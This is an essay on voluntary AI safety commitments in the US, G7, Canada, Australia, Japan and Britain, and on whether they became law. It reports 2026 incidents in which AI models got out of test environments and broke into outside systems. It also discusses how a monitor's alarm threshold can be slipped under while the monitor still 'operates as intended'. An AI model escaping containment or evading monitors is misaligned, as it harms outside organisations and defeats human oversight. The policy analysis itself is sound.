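In July 2023 the Biden administration had no statutory power to require safety commitments from AI developers, so it asked for voluntary ones, and seven companies agreed. In 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, the Trump administration obtained promises from six companies in much the same way. In between, Biden made part of the 2023 pledge a legal reporting duty, which Trump cancelled on his first day back in office. Only one federal law addresses a subject the pledges covered. It deals with sexual images, and its sponsors introduced it before any company signed the pledge on that subject.

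### Eight commitments and sixteen companies

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the original commitments on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments include red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it could do, and protecting a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

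| What the companies promised | Later American rule on the subject |
|---|---|
| Red-team models before release, partly with independent experts | Duty to report test results, 2023 order (revoked) |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | Duty to report to the Commerce Department, 2023 order (revoked) |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Duty to report how weights are protected, 2023 order (revoked) |
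| Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | None known |
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | California's AI transparency law |
| Publish each model's capabilities, limits and suitable uses | State laws on frontier models, for the largest developers |
| Research the risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy | None known |
| Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer | None known |

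The original pledges, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied their model-specific promises only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. A company could have kept releasing models as powerful as GPT-4 without having to test them under the pledges. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the benchmark to each company's own best model, so the promises also covered developers like Cohere that were not competing to build the most powerful models.

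The White House presented the pledge as temporary. The companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the companies had not specified who would audit their technology or hold them to account.

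### Whether the companies kept their promises

No official ever checked whether the companies kept their commitments. The most thorough attempt was an academic study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the White House text, then searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

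The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. Early signatories did much better than later ones:

| Signed | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (seven companies) | 69% | OpenAI, 83% | Inflection, 37% |
| September 2023 (eight companies) | 45% | IBM, 53% | Several, 37% |
| July 2024 | 13% | Apple, 13% | Apple, 13% |

Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date, which partly explains its result.

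The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The next lowest average was 34 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Watermarking had the highest average, 92 percent, but that includes full marks for the eight companies that made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent, still the best result for any commitment.

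A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish only some of what the study looked for. Developers have good security reasons not to disclose how they guard their weights, so the 17 percent doesn't show that eleven companies left theirs unprotected. Other scores were generous. Every company earned a point for joining a forum for sharing information because all belonged to a consortium run by a government institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the government access to their models. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

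The study also can't show how much the pledge changed companies' behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher because they already worked in line with it, and the six top scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work on advanced models. If so, the White House had mostly written down what the leading developers were already doing. That would have made the commitments easy to enact, and the administration did enact some of them.

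### A reporting duty that lasted about a year

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold South Korea later chose. A lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

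The order required a developer above the threshold to report its training plans, how it protected the weights, and the results of its red-teaming. These subjects come from three of the eight commitments, but the commitments included running the tests, while the order required only reporting them. A developer that had done no testing could have complied by telling the Commerce Department so.

The link between the order and the pledge is fairly well documented. When the White House announced the commitments in July 2023, it also said an order was coming, and in October it described the order as building on the work that produced them. The duty was legally enforceable, since refusing to supply information under the Defense Production Act is a crime. By the end of January 2024 the administration said it was using the Act to compel reports, and the Commerce Department ran a trial survey of developers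 that year.

Regular reporting required a regulation, and in September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed one. Companies would have had to report every quarter on large training runs under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau took comments until October and had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, which removed the instruction to collect the reports. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) said that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

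That part of the pledge was therefore legally binding for about a year, until the requirement was revoked. A finished regulation would probably have lasted longer, because an agency normally has to consult the public before it repeals one. As Wang and colleagues note, nobody withdrew the promises themselves, so the developers' commitments became purely voluntary again.

### Watermarks in California

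In the watermarking commitment, the companies promised to mark AI-generated audio and images so that users could recognise them. The mark was to identify the service or model that made the content, but not the user. The companies also promised to build tools that let people check whether a particular file came from their systems.

California's AI Transparency Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, has the same parts as the pledge and also leaves out text. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. The provider must embed hidden data in each image, video or audio file that names the provider and the system and gives the time of creation. It must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free tool for checking whether its system made a file. The penalty for a violation is $5,000 a day.

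The free checking tool is the similarity that most suggests a link between the White House pledge and the California statute. Many codes ask for labels, including the EU's ethics guidelines and China's labelling guide, but few ask each company to publish a detector for its own output. The EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks but does not make providers offer a detector. But the California statute does not mention the pledge, and several companies had built detectors on their own before legislators got involved. Without a sponsor's statement or a committee analysis naming the pledge, the link is plausible but not documented, so the watermarking promise stays in the voluntary row.

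The law also covers image generators such as Midjourney, which never signed a White House pledge. The legislature had planned for it to take effect in January 2026, then moved the date to 2 August 2026, three years after the 2023 pledge, to match the EU's marking duty.

### The pledge on sexual images

The pledges on sexual images are a less clear example of a pledge becoming law than they first appear. On 12 September 2024 the White House announced commitments from Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages used to train models. They promised to source training data responsibly and keep image-based sexual abuse out of it. All but Common Crawl also promised to test their models for this kind of misuse and to remove nude images from training data where appropriate. Eight months later Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a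 crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, almost three months before the pledge, so the pledge could not have prompted it. In May, the White House had called on companies to act, so the administration and the senators were working on the problem at about the same time. Both were responding to widely reported cases in which people had used AI to make fake nude pictures of schoolgirls and celebrities.

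The Act also covers different conduct. In 2024 the AI developers promised to clean their training data, but the Act doesn't require this, so a company that broke its promise by training an image model on non-consensual pornography would not violate the Act. The Act punishes people who publish non-consensual intimate images. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule the FTC enforces.

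The pledge therefore remains voluntary, and the law is separate from it. The law's passage suggests what Congress needs in order to pass anything on AI. The victims were easy to identify, the conduct was easy to define, and both parties supported the bill, which survived the change of president that ended the White House's own effort.

### Executive Order 14409

By the spring of 2026 the Trump administration had come to want to examine AI models before their release. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* attributes the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Officials drafted an order requiring 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May.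 PBS quoted him as saying he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China.

On 2 June he signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with three steps:

- A developer asks whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
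- If it does, the developer can let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government together choose those partners, which might include operators of power grids or hospitals that need to fix their systems first.

Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that shared its model for only two days would still be participating. It doesn't have to wait for the results or act on them. Under the order, this section also can't be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That restrains officials who might want to make the voluntary process compulsory, but it can't stop Congress from passing a licensing law.

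| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those above a threshold of computing power | Those that volunteer |
| What the government receives | Documents on training, security and tests | The model itself |
| Legal force | Defense Production Act | None on developers |
| Place in December 2026 | Revoked | Still voluntary |

The weaker order could give officials better information, because they learn more from running a model themselves than from reading the company's summary of its own tests. But they can do this only when the developer is willing to share the model.

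According to Liu, some in industry called the order a sensible first attempt and others dismissed it as toothless, while policy groups immediately asked Congress to make the review mandatory. Liu would like the review to become part of federal purchasing, as the government's cybersecurity framework did. The government could refuse to buy models that had skipped the review, but the order does not make the review a condition of purchase.

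### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Over the summer, AI models repeatedly broke into outside systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Claude models got out of Anthropic's test environments and accessed other organisations' systems, alongside incidents at OpenAI and Meta. On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House, and he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 pledges, were not among the six companies.

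Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor what models can do during training and use, and keep them from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
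- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Large companies already check their accounts this way. For decades American firms ran internal controls, internal audits, outside auditors and board audit committees under a mixture of law, stock exchange rules and custom. After the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress tightened the arrangement with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a public body to inspect the auditors and barred them from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The AI signatories have copied the arrangement without the inspector or the rules on independence, and each will choose and pay its own auditor.

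The bigger gap is that an auditor under the accord assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a developer sets its monitor to raise an alarm when an agent tries more than 100 passwords an hour on an outside system, an agent that gets in after 50 attempts won't trigger the alarm, yet the monitor will have operated as intended. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have the same weakness.

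Still, the accord improves on the 2023 pledges in one respect. Reporters asked in 2023 who would audit the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories have now agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, which was not possible with a promise to "empower" a safety team. A state attorney general could argue that a company that missed the date had misled its customers.

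The accord drops several subjects from the 2023 pledges, including watermarks and public reports on each model. The four layers pass information up to the board, and none requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

### Supporters and critics of self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Asked who would deal with misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, the federal agency best placed to punish a company for breaking a public promise. He also argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to inspect them, although the signatories had just agreed to outside inspection.

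The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a better case. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard and "in many ways a positive step", though it leaves other questions about governing these models unanswered. The accord's speed supports this view. Six companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while the EU's general-purpose AI rules took more than five years from proposal to enforcement. If the first audits go badly, the companies can change the method without waiting for a legislature. A statute written in 2023 would probably have targeted chatbots rather than agents, which were involved in the worst incidents of 2026.

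Opponents had set out their position two weeks earlier in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Twenty organisations signed it, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen. They credited the companies with progress on voluntary transparency but argued that such agreements reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for safety standards that the government sets and can enforce, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that lets states go further. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks.

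The critics gained some evidence on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began attacking outside systems. The staff responsible for noticing the danger had done so, but no one could make the company act on their warnings. The accord might help, because an independent board committee is harder to ignore than a staff email. But the directors work for the same company, and under commercial pressure they may reach the same decision as its executives. Two committed directors could make a great difference at one company while a passive committee at another did nothing, and outsiders would not know which committee was effective.

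### Bills and preemption

Congress has had many draft AI bills, and almost all of them also raise the question of whether federal law should override state AI laws, known as federal preemption. Disagreement over preemption has done more to keep bills from passing than any disagreement about safety.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The ban would have preempted state laws without setting a federal standard. In December 2025 Trump tried again to override state laws, with an executive order that told officials to prepare legislation. The resulting proposal, published in March 2026, calls for a uniform federal framework that would override conflicting state laws, according to the National Governors Association's *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Justice Department also joined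 xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

Later drafts offered more safety regulation in return for preemption:

| Draft | What developers would face | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House, June 2026 | Audits of leading developers twice a year | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | A duty of care; government power to block unsafe models | Override of state AI laws |

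Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the House draft. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would also write existing federal programmes into law. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

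The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a separate text by the same two members dated 22 July, shows how hard it is to write the duty itself. It requires a developer to reduce the risk of catastrophe until the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. If two models had the same small chance of helping someone build a biological weapon, one that speeds up cancer research could pass while one that writes advertising could fail. Economists would find this reasonable, but an inspector would have to put a number on both the risk and the benefits, and the developer would have every reason to be optimistic about the benefits.

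The Senate draft came closest to what the critics wanted. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care, under which a company that failed to take reasonable precautions would break the law even if no specific rule covered its mistake. The draft would also have given the government a power over releases that Trump had ruled out in June. By then, negotiators already disagreed about how far to go, as *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported, although theirs was still the bill most likely to pass that year. On 29 September, while the executives were at the White House, a Senate bill to give the government 45 days' access to new models also failed to advance.

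Some developers want legislation. On 2 June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. It proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy recent and pending state laws into a national one (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A company that already has to follow California's rules for frontier models would lose little from this, and its rivals would have to follow the same rules everywhere. The company would lose much more if states could still pass stricter laws afterwards, so the plan's value to OpenAI depends heavily on whether the federal law preempts state laws.

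Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators stationed inside the laboratories, and government power to block dangerous training runs. A developer with a much stronger new model might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. Sacks has a point about incentives, since Anthropic can bear costly rules more easily than a start-up can. But a company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to ask for officials who can stop its own training runs.

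By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals. Any bill that has not passed when the current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Forestalling a law or preparing one

The signatories conceded in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and promised to take the steps whether or not a law required them. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg each told reporters that the accord was only a start, but Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks treated it as complete. Basu describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the summer's failures.

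In the economists' model of forestalling, firms take enough voluntary action that lobbying for a law is no longer worth the cost. The accord fits this model badly. The groups that wanted a law are still asking for one, and a pledge that six companies can drop at any time was never likely to satisfy them. More importantly, a federal law was already unlikely. Two weeks before the signing, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president opposed to regulation. Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. The accord therefore probably didn't prevent a federal law in 2026.

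The accord may have strengthened those obstacles. A senator who doesn't want to vote for a duty of care can now point to auditors and board committees, and Malhotra and colleagues found in experiments that even modest voluntary programmes make officials less keen on strict rules. If Congress returns to preemption in 2027, companies could also use the accord to argue that state laws only duplicate an existing national system of audits. A voluntary pledge would then help to remove binding rules, which is worse for its critics than delaying new ones.

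The main evidence that the accord is a step toward a law is the companies' own lobbying. Amodei is asking for much stricter rules than the ones he signed, and OpenAI wants a federal statute. Both may want rules that also bind their rivals, as DuPont did for ozone-damaging chemicals. Nvidia has less reason to want this because it sells chips to all the developers, and Meta and xAI have not published anything comparable to Amodei's plan. The six signatories do not share a position on legislation, so the accord can't be a joint strategy for getting it.

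If Congress one day requires audits, that would not by itself show that the idea came from the accord. In June the House draft had proposed audits twice a year, and the twenty organisations had asked for compulsory ones in their letter before the executives met. The accord is more likely to contribute detail. Auditors hired by 31 December will need criteria to audit against, and the companies' first chance to write these down is in the control standards due in January. If they publish standards specific enough for an outsider to test, legislators and purchasing officials will have a text to copy, as British ministers had with the code for connected devices. If each company keeps its standards private, legislators will have only the general promise to enact.

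## The G7 code and the codes of Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK, from 2023

Canada and Australia each had a voluntary AI code that legislators could have copied into a proposed law on the same subject, but neither proposal passed. Britain's government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful AI models but has not introduced a bill. Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but it has no penalties. In October 2023, Canada, Japan and Britain agreed on an international code for AI developers with the other members of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. That code is still voluntary everywhere.

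### The Hiroshima code

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and started talks on AI at the Hiroshima summit. On 30 October, the day President Biden signed his executive order on AI, the G7 leaders published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The code is meant for universities and public bodies as well as companies. It sets no threshold of computing power, so developers decide whether their systems count as advanced.

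| Action in the G7 code | Counterpart in the White House pledges of July 2023 |
|---|---|
| 1. Find, assess and reduce risks before and after release | Red-teaming before release |
| 2. Look for flaws, incidents and misuse after release | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| 3. Publish each system's capabilities, limits and suitable uses | The same |
| 4. Share information about risks and incidents | The same, for risks |
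| 5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management | None |
| 6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders | The same, for model weights |
| 7. Help users recognise AI-generated content | The same, for audio and images |
| 8. Research the risks to society, safety and security | The same, for risks to society |
| 9. Build AI for problems such as climate change, health and education | The same |
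| 10. Support international technical standards | None |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property in training data | None |

The overlap with the White House pledges is unsurprising, since the White House had presented them in July as complementing the Hiroshima talks. Several of the actions also have qualifications that let companies avoid them. For example, developers should mark AI-generated content "where technically feasible", and a company can decide that marking text is not feasible.

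In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for ways to monitor how organisations applied the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD launched a questionnaire for this in February 2025. The questions cover, among other things, how an organisation identifies risks, secures its information and authenticates content, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name.

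Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists thirteen companies that had promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven of the thirteen are Japanese. Meta and xAI are not on the list. By April 2025, 19 organisations had reported (OECD, *A milestone in international AI transparency*), and the first round eventually produced 25 reports (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*).

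The OECD analysed the reports that September. According to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), the main finding was that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks. The large technology companies were ahead of the others in assessing risks to society as a whole, and few other organisations used watermarks or similar tools.

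These findings describe what companies wrote about themselves. If a developer answers that it tests every major model for help with biological weapons, readers learn that it claims to run a test, but not how long the test lasted, what the model did, or whether the company changed anything afterwards. The OECD lists participants on its website, but CADE notes that this is not an endorsement or certification. Companies also choose whether to take part, and those with the weakest practices have the least reason to do so.

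Still, the questionnaire is an improvement on a pledge alone. Wang and colleagues had to search sixteen companies' websites to check whether they had kept their White House promises, while anyone can read the OECD reports side by side. A false answer about testing would also be easier to challenge as deceptive than a vague promise. The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire in June 2026 and invited organisations to report by 1 September for its next review (OECD, 2026).

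No statute or regulation is known to name the G7 code as the source of a duty. The nearest references are indirect:

- The EU's AI Act told officials to take account of "international approaches" when they organised codes of practice, without specifying any.
- Japan's 2025 law requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, which in practice include the Hiroshima code.
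- The official explanatory report on the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI lists the G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima process among the declarations that inspired the negotiators. The convention itself does not contain the eleven actions.

The OECD warns that reporting to it under the G7 code "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". The code was always likely to stay voluntary, because the G7 cannot legislate and its members disagreed about regulation. In 2023 the EU was completing its AI Act, while Japan preferred guidelines. All the members could accept the code because it left each government to decide what to do with it.

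### Canada's bridge to a bill that died

In June 2022, before it had a code, Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of a larger bill, C-27, that would also have rewritten privacy law. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, and more for the worst offences. It left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, which the government expected to take at least two years.

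Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) had no rules for general-purpose systems, and ChatGPT appeared five months after the bill was introduced. In September 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, published a voluntary code on advanced generative AI to apply until AIDA could take effect. Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of language models, signed it, as did BlackBerry, Telus and others. Signatories that offered a generative system to the public promised to have it audited by outsiders before release, publish a description of the types of training data, and provide a free way to detect its output.

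In November 2023 Champagne proposed amendments that would have extended AIDA to general-purpose systems, the subject of the code. A parliamentary committee had the text, but it spent much of 2024 on the privacy half of C-27 and never finished. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and suspended Parliament, which ended every bill still before it.

The suspension ended AIDA, but it doesn't explain why Trudeau's Liberal Party didn't reintroduce the bill after winning the election that April under Mark Carney. Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in June 2025 that the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. By the end of that year the government had introduced no replacement.

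AIDA had few defenders by then. Campaigners objected that the government had written it without public consultation, and that the official enforcing it would report to the minister responsible for promoting the industry. Some business leaders opposed the whole approach. Tobi Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, had refused to support even the voluntary code, saying that Canada needed builders more than referees. Obama's privacy bill failed in much the same way, without the support of either industry or privacy advocates.

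The government kept promoting the code after the bill died. In March 2025 it published a guide for companies that manage AI systems and announced six new signatories, including Intel and the bank CIBC. The code had no expiry date, and the signatories had not agreed to any next step if no law passed, so the code stays in place by default and remains voluntary.

### Australia's two sets of guardrails

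Australia came closer than any other country to testing whether a ready-made text is enough to make a voluntary code binding. On 5 September 2024, its government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails" and proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. Nine guardrails were almost word for word the same in both lists. They covered accountability, risk management, data governance, testing, human oversight, informing users, letting people challenge decisions, sharing information with other companies in the supply chain, and keeping records.

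Australia's voluntary guardrails and its proposed mandatory ones differed only in the tenth. The voluntary version asked organisations to consult the people their systems affect, while the mandatory one would have required an assessment certifying that the organisation complied with the other nine. Suppose a recruitment agency buys software that ranks job applicants. The voluntary standard asks it to test the software and keep records, but there is no penalty under the standard if it does neither. Hiring would probably have counted as high-risk under the proposal, so someone would have had to certify the system before the agency could use it.

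The overlap was meant to prepare companies that adopted the standard early for the law. If Parliament had legislated, the documented link between the voluntary standard and binding law would have been among the strongest for any AI code. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails until officials had reviewed the gaps in existing law. In October the government's National AI Centre condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six practices. On 2 December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan that dropped the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws, sector regulators and a new AI safety institute.

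Australia lacked several of the conditions that had helped Britain's device code. The British government knew which products it wanted to regulate, and an inspector could check compliance with its three rules. In Australia there was agreement on the guardrails, but they were the least controversial part. In its paper, the Australian government still asked the public how to define "high-risk", and offered three legal designs: changing existing laws one by one, passing a framework law that would amend them, or passing a single AI act.

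No Australian scandal comparable to the Mirai attack had forced the government to act. Labor was re-elected in May 2025 with a larger majority, but this helped the guardrails less than it might have, because Ed Husic, the minister behind them, lost his place in the cabinet. Tim Ayres took over as industry minister while the government was looking for ways to raise productivity.

The voluntary standard may have made the retreat easier, because ministers could drop the law and still point to official guidance. If so, it helped forestall the law only in a weak sense, since companies may have done little to follow it. No published figures show how many did. The government seems to have acted on the economic argument without waiting to learn whether voluntary compliance was working.

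Its best argument is that Australian law already forbids discrimination, misleading conduct and misuse of personal data, whatever technology a company uses. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority justifies having no AI rules in the same way. But these laws mostly take effect after the harm, when someone complains. An applicant ranked last by the agency's software may never learn that software was involved, and if the agency has no duty to keep records, she would struggle to prove anything. The testing and record-keeping guardrails, which companies can now skip, were meant to fill that gap.

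### Japan's law without penalties

In April 2024 two Japanese ministries merged their earlier guidance into the AI Guidelines for Business, a voluntary text for companies that develop, provide or use AI. The guidelines contain ten principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, and advise developers of the most advanced systems to follow the Hiroshima code, which is also voluntary.

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. It created an AI headquarters led by the prime minister, required a national plan, and gave companies a duty to cooperate with the government's measures. Officials can collect information, look into cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and offer guidance and advice, but they cannot fine a company that ignores the advice. On Abbott and Snidal's three dimensions, the duty to cooperate is formally binding but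 imprecise, and no one can impose a penalty for breaching it. The law therefore leaves the business guidelines voluntary.

Japanese officials do not see their voluntary approach as unfinished. In 2021 the economy ministry concluded that general binding rules on AI were unnecessary for the time being. It argued that technology changes too fast for fixed rules, so the government should set goals, let companies choose how to meet them and expect them to explain their choices. Existing laws on privacy, copyright and product liability still apply. Large Japanese companies also have reason to take official requests seriously, because they deal with the same ministries for decades over licences, subsidies and other matters. The government was also worried that Japan was slow to adopt AI, and hoped light regulation would attract developers.

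Under this argument, Japan did not fail to make its code binding, because the government never intended to. Japan is the clearest case among the AI codes of a government that prefers soft law for its own sake.

The main objection is that informal pressure works best on the companies that need it least. A Japanese bank wants to stay on good terms with its ministry, but a foreign developer with few staff in Tokyo may not care. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from generating sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature, but governments that could fine it were also pressing it to act, so the episode doesn't show that a Japanese request would have worked alone.

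Officials also depend on companies for evidence that a stronger law is needed. If a developer declines to share its test results, the government may not learn of the need until someone is hurt, and the Diet would then have to pass the law. Defenders can argue that a penalty written in 2025 might have targeted the wrong systems. That is a fair objection to detailed technical rules but a weaker one to a power to demand information, which would stay useful however the technology changed.

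### Britain's principles and its missing bill

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government set out five principles for AI:

- safety, security and robustness;
- transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress.

Most codes are addressed to companies, but the UK's principles were for regulators to apply within their existing powers. The government planned to start without legislation and later, if necessary, give regulators a statutory duty to have regard to the principles. It never imposed that duty. In February 2024 it asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April.

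The approach let regulators decide what fairness or safety meant in the industries they knew, but it also divided responsibility. If a British recruitment agency's software rejects an applicant unfairly, the data protection regulator may deal with the lack of an explanation and the equality regulator with the discrimination, while no regulator is responsible for the model itself. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator and a new act in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

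Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the plan. No bill had followed by September 2026 (Heaton, 2026, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*). That autumn, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacked the data centres and energy to build a superintelligent system, and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

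John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese cites, thought the minister had overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that is not a ban on training. More importantly, the argument applies only to models made in Britain. British hospitals and businesses mostly use models that American companies trained abroad, and Labour had promised to regulate those companies.

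For now the government relies on its AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists and tests models with the developers' consent. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when officials and companies disagree about a risk. The committee found ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of power to halt a release.

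The government's account supports the committee's position on access. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament in October that officials had spent recent weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. They succeeded, and the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but a regulator with a statutory right to test would not have had to negotiate for access.

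### A cybersecurity bill and a compact

Britain's first binding powers over AI developers may come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and water. The government tabled an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents on 19 October 2026, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

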